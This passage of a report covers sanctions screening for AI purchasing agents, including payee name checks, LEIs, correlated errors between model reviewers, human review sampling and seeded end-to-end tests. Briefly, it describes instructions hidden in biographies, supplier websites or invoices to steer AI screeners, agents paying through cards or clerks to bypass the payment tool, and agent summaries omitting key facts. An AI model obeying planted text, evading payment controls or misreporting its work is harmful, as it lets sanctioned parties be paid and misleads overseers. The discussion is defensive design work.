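The firm also has to block the other ways an agent could pay someone. An agent that has a company card, or that can email a clerk to ask for a transfer, can pay without using the tool. The agent also should not be able to change a supplier's bank details by itself, because the tool relies on the supplier file.

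Some of these controls already exist for other purposes. In PYMNTS's *B2B Payments Already Have the Controls AI Agents Need* (2026), Ryan Taylor of the payments company WEX says that programmable controls like those on virtual cards could solve one of the hardest problems with agents. WEX has a commercial interest in that view, and a spending limit would not reveal that a payee was on a sanctions list.

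The firm can't leave the screening to its bank either. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation forbids banks from checking the payer or payee against the EU's asset-freeze lists during an instant euro transfer. Each bank must instead check its own customers at least once a day, and immediately after any new listing. So the firm would be relying on Korvan's bank to compare Korvan with the EU list. Banks may still screen these transfers against other countries' lists.

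### Registration numbers and the Legal Entity Identifier

Searching by number avoids most problems with names, but a national registration number is unique only within its own register. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that works across countries. Its last two characters are check digits, which let software reject most mistyped codes before looking them up.

The main weakness of LEIs is that most companies don't have one. *The LEI in Numbers* (Kech, 2026) counts just over 3.1 million active LEIs worldwide at the end of June 2026, while Britain's company register alone has about five million companies. Kech, who runs the foundation in charge of the system, reports that issuers had checked every detail of 87.9% of the records against public sources. But the renewal rate was only 57.1%, so many records had missed their yearly update. A purchasing agent should use an LEI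 when a supplier has one and otherwise ask for a national registration number.

LEI records can also help to find a parent company with an unrelated name, which name matching would rarely find. About 99% of registrants have reported information about their parents, though some may have only given a reason for not naming one. "Parent" means a company that includes the supplier in its consolidated accounts, so the records would not normally show a listed person with a 35% stake in a holding company.

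LEIs are public, so Korvan could copy Corvane's onto its own invoice. Like any number a supplier provides, an LEI has to be linked to the account that will receive the money.

### Checking that a name fits an account

Banks in the euro area have had to offer such a check since 9 October 2025, and those in other EU countries must do so by 9 July 2027. The payer enters a name and an account number, and the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they match before the payer can authorise the transfer. If they don't match, the payer's bank must warn the payer that the money may go to someone else. If they almost match, it must also show the name on the account.

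A near match can give the agent the identifier it was missing. If the bank returned "Korvan Marine", the payment tool could send that name to screening. The bank's matching rules would determine whether "Corvane Marine Supply Ltd" counts as a near match or a complete mismatch, but the payer would get a warning either way.

The check has several gaps:

- The payer can ignore the warning, because the regulation says the check must not prevent a payer from authorising the transfer.
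- Businesses can opt out when they submit many payments as a package, which is how a large firm may pay its suppliers.
- Banks outside the scheme can't answer. The European Payments Council's *How should the PSPs inform the requesters (payers) about the outcome* tells participating banks not to send them requests.
- The reply may be that the check was not possible. According to the Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025), the payer must then receive the same warning as for a mismatch.

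A human payer might stop at the warning, but an agent may give it no more weight than any other text. The payment tool should therefore hold the payment unless there is a full match. This would delay payments to many innocent suppliers whose banks are outside the scheme, and the firm would need another way to confirm their accounts, such as calling a number it obtained independently.

A full match shows only that the account's name matches the one the payer entered. The account could still belong to a different company from the one in the payer's database, or to a company owned by a listed party. For example, if Korvan's owner set up a second company called Corvane Marine Supply and opened an account for it, the check would return a full match.

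Checking a number instead of a name would help here. The regulation lets banks compare the account with a tax number, a European company identifier or an LEI. If the agent entered the real Corvane's LEI, the second company's account should fail the check. This works only if the payer's bank offers the option and the payee's bank has the number on file.

### A fixed rule for dates and a model for names

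People need a different division of work, because dates of birth do much of what registration numbers do for companies. After the Turkish study of alert clearing, Huyut proposed giving the dates to a fixed rule and only the names to the model. The process would run like this:

1. Code compares the customer's date of birth with every date on the list entry. A clear conflict clears the alert.
2. If there is no conflict, the model judges whether the names are the same, variants of one name or truly different.
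3. The alert is eligible for clearance on the name alone only if the model is confident that the names differ and they are not near-transliterations of each other. All other alerts go to a person.
4. Code checks that the final decision follows from the findings about the date and name. Any contradiction also goes to a person.

Nobody has tested this combination, but Huyut's breakdown of the errors gives a rough idea of what it might prevent. The table leaves out the records with faulty dates.

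| Model | Misses | Blamed on a date conflict | Contradicted the model's own findings | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 18 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 6 | 17 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 11 |

If the rule and the consistency check removed all the errors in the two middle columns, the miss rates would fall from 1.5–2.2% to 0.1–1.0%. That is optimistic, because a model that wrongly found a date conflict might also have misjudged the name. The consistency check also would not catch Gemma's main error, which was to label a variant as a different name and then make a decision consistent with that label.

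The consistency check would create little extra work, since the models' decisions agreed with their own findings in at least 98.6% of alerts. Step 3 could create much more, because many of the innocent customers the models cleared had surnames resembling a listed person's, and a strict test for near-transliterations could send them all back to reviewers.

A fixed rule for names would not be a good substitute for the model. One simple rule cleared any alert with a low spelling score. Its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 3.5% when Huyut added embeddings to the candidate search, because it cleared alerts for Turkish spellings that only the embeddings had found.

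### Two models with opposing roles

OpenSanctions uses a two-model review to merge list entries. An ordinary matching program first proposes a pair of records that share enough structured evidence. One model then acts as an analyst and the other as a sceptical senior reviewer. If they disagree, the case goes to a person.

The models receive separate written instructions for each type of list. The instructions for terrorist groups include a warning not to merge the Real IRA, the Provisional IRA and the Continuity IRA. Those for senior politicians include a note that the CIA's list of world leaders is often out of date. In one case, the records described deputy council members in two Austrian villages, Schlins and Schruns. The structured similarity score was 0.97, but the model identified the villages as different places and rejected the match.

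OpenSanctions previously reviewed by hand every pair of entries that lacked perfect structured evidence, which left many likely duplicates unprocessed. The two models let it process far more of them. But merging list entries is a different task from clearing a customer, so a firm that copied the design for screening should clear an alert only if both models would clear it.

### Whether two models make the same mistakes

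A simple formula gives the share of listed parties that two models both miss. If each model misses a share m, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured r for models that judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Pairs that combined a leading commercial model with a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. The table applies these correlations to two models that each miss 2% of listed parties.

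| Pair of models | Correlation | Listed parties that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 0.04% |
| A leading model and a small open-weight one | 0.07 | 0.18% |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.1% |

With two leading models, the second would catch fewer than half of the listed parties that the first missed. A weaker second model could catch more of them. If the open-weight model missed 10% of listed parties but the correlation stayed at 0.07, both models would miss about 0.5%. The open-weight model would probably also disagree with the first model more often, which would create more work for reviewers.

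The correlations come from a different task, so they show only that independence is a poor assumption. Kohli (2026) found a similar result in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Together, the models gave about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli chose many questions on which people disagree, so some of those errors may be matters of opinion.

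*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Giving models opposing roles, as OpenSanctions does, may reduce this problem, but a second model can't find a conflict in a record that neither model has seen.

Both models may also read the same misleading text. OpenSanctions expects that someone will eventually hide instructions to AI models in a biography on a government website. A supplier could do the same on its own website or in an invoice. Such instructions would not affect a fixed comparison of registration numbers.

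A rule-based program and a language model may make a better pair, because Smith and colleagues found that they tend to fail in different ways. But a firm that required both to agree before clearing an alert would keep most of the program's false alerts. Before choosing any pair of methods, a firm should test both on the same labelled cases and count the listed parties that both miss.

### Why reviewers should check cleared alerts

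Huyut recommends drawing the sample for human review from cleared alerts, because a person already looks at the alerts a model escalates. If the model wrongly clears an alert, the payment goes ahead and nobody sees the error.

A small random sample of cleared customers will often contain no misses (listed people the model wrongly cleared), even if the model is poor. In Huyut's test, Gemma cleared 1,663 customers with alerts, of whom 17 were listed, so a sample of 300 would have contained about three misses. That test had an unusually large share of listed people. If one in 15,000 cleared customers were listed, as in the example in the previous section, a sample of 300 would contain no misses 98% of the time.

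A firm can catch more errors with the same number of reviews by sampling most heavily where its model tends to fail. For Gemma, that would mean alerts it cleared because the names were "different". The firm can also hide known listed parties among the ordinary alerts. Reviewers should compare the records before they read the model's explanation, because Qwen often gave a correct analysis and then made the wrong decision.

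EU law will soon require human involvement in some of these decisions. Article 76(5) of Regulation 2024/1624, also on EUR-Lex, applies from 10 July 2027 to banks and other businesses covered by the EU's money-laundering rules. It allows them to use automated or AI-based decisions on three conditions:

- The system uses only data that the business obtained through its customer checks.
- Decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to change the level of checks are subject to "meaningful human intervention".
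- The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity.

The article does not define "meaningful", and it is unclear whether clearing one alert counts as a decision to accept or keep a customer. If it does count, letting a model clear thousands of alerts with no human involvement could break the rule, even if people review the cases it escalates. The regulation usually does not cover an ordinary manufacturer, so the manufacturer's purchasing agent would not need to comply, but its bank would.

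### Testing the whole agent

Regulators' seeded tests usually stop when the software raises an alert, but a test of an agent should continue to the point where the payment would have been sent. The tester gives the agent ordinary purchase requests in a copy of the firm's systems, with a simulated bank, and hides known cases among normal suppliers.

| Seeded case | What the agent meets | Right result |
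|---|---|---|
| Exact name | An invoice from a supplier under its listed name | No payment |
| Altered name | A listed supplier with a new spelling or script | No payment |
| Namesake | An unlisted supplier that shares a listed name but has a different, verified registration number | Payment |
| Owned company | An unlisted supplier that listed people own through a holding company | No payment |

Any payment to a listed or blocked party counts as a miss, whatever the agent reports. The cases with namesakes show whether the agent avoids misses only by refusing everyone. Some cases should include a technical fault, such as a screening service that returns an error or a database that shows only its first result.

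The tester should run the cases twice, first with the outside checks on and then with them off. An agent that never screens anyone could pass the first run because the payment tool does the screening. The second run shows how much the firm depends on that tool.

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the firm needs about 300 listed cases with no miss. If an agent's miss rate is exactly 1%, the probability that it misses none of n independent cases is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. To allow for some misses, the firm must choose a larger test in advance.

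| Misses allowed | Listed cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Even a good agent can fail the test, since one with a true miss rate of 0.5% would miss at least one of 299 cases about 78% of the time. The firm can't simply add cases after a failure until the results improve, because that would raise the chance of passing a bad agent.

The 299 cases must all be different, because running 30 suppliers ten times each only measures how consistently the agent handles those 30. Each type of case also needs its own 299, which makes about 900 in total for exact names, altered names and owned companies. A test with only 100 altered names and no misses would show a miss rate below about 3% for that group. The firm should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the screening settings.

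If the large company in the earlier example cut its miss rate from 25% to 1%, it would approve about one listed party every four years instead of six a year. This holds only if the listed parties it meets are no harder to recognise than those in the test.

### What to record

The payment tool should write the record itself, because an agent's summary can leave out the fact that mattered. For each payment, the record should contain:

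- the original request and invoice
- every supplier record that the search found, including any the agent didn't open
- each identifier, with its source and the date someone checked it
- the exact names screened, the threshold, the version of the list and the full reply
- the bank's reply about the account name
- the owners identified and the share still unknown
- the versions of the model and its instructions, its findings and its decision
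- any unresolved conflict, and the name of the person who approved the payment anyway

This record would show an investigator which step failed. It would also let the firm search old payments again when a government adds a name to its list or a supplier's hidden owner is discovered.

Article 77 of the same EU regulation requires the businesses it covers to keep customer-check and transaction records for five years after the customer relationship ends or a one-off transaction takes place. They must then delete personal data unless another law or an authority requires them to keep it. US sanctions rules require ten years, so a firm subject to both needs to work out which records it must keep longer before setting its software to delete any.
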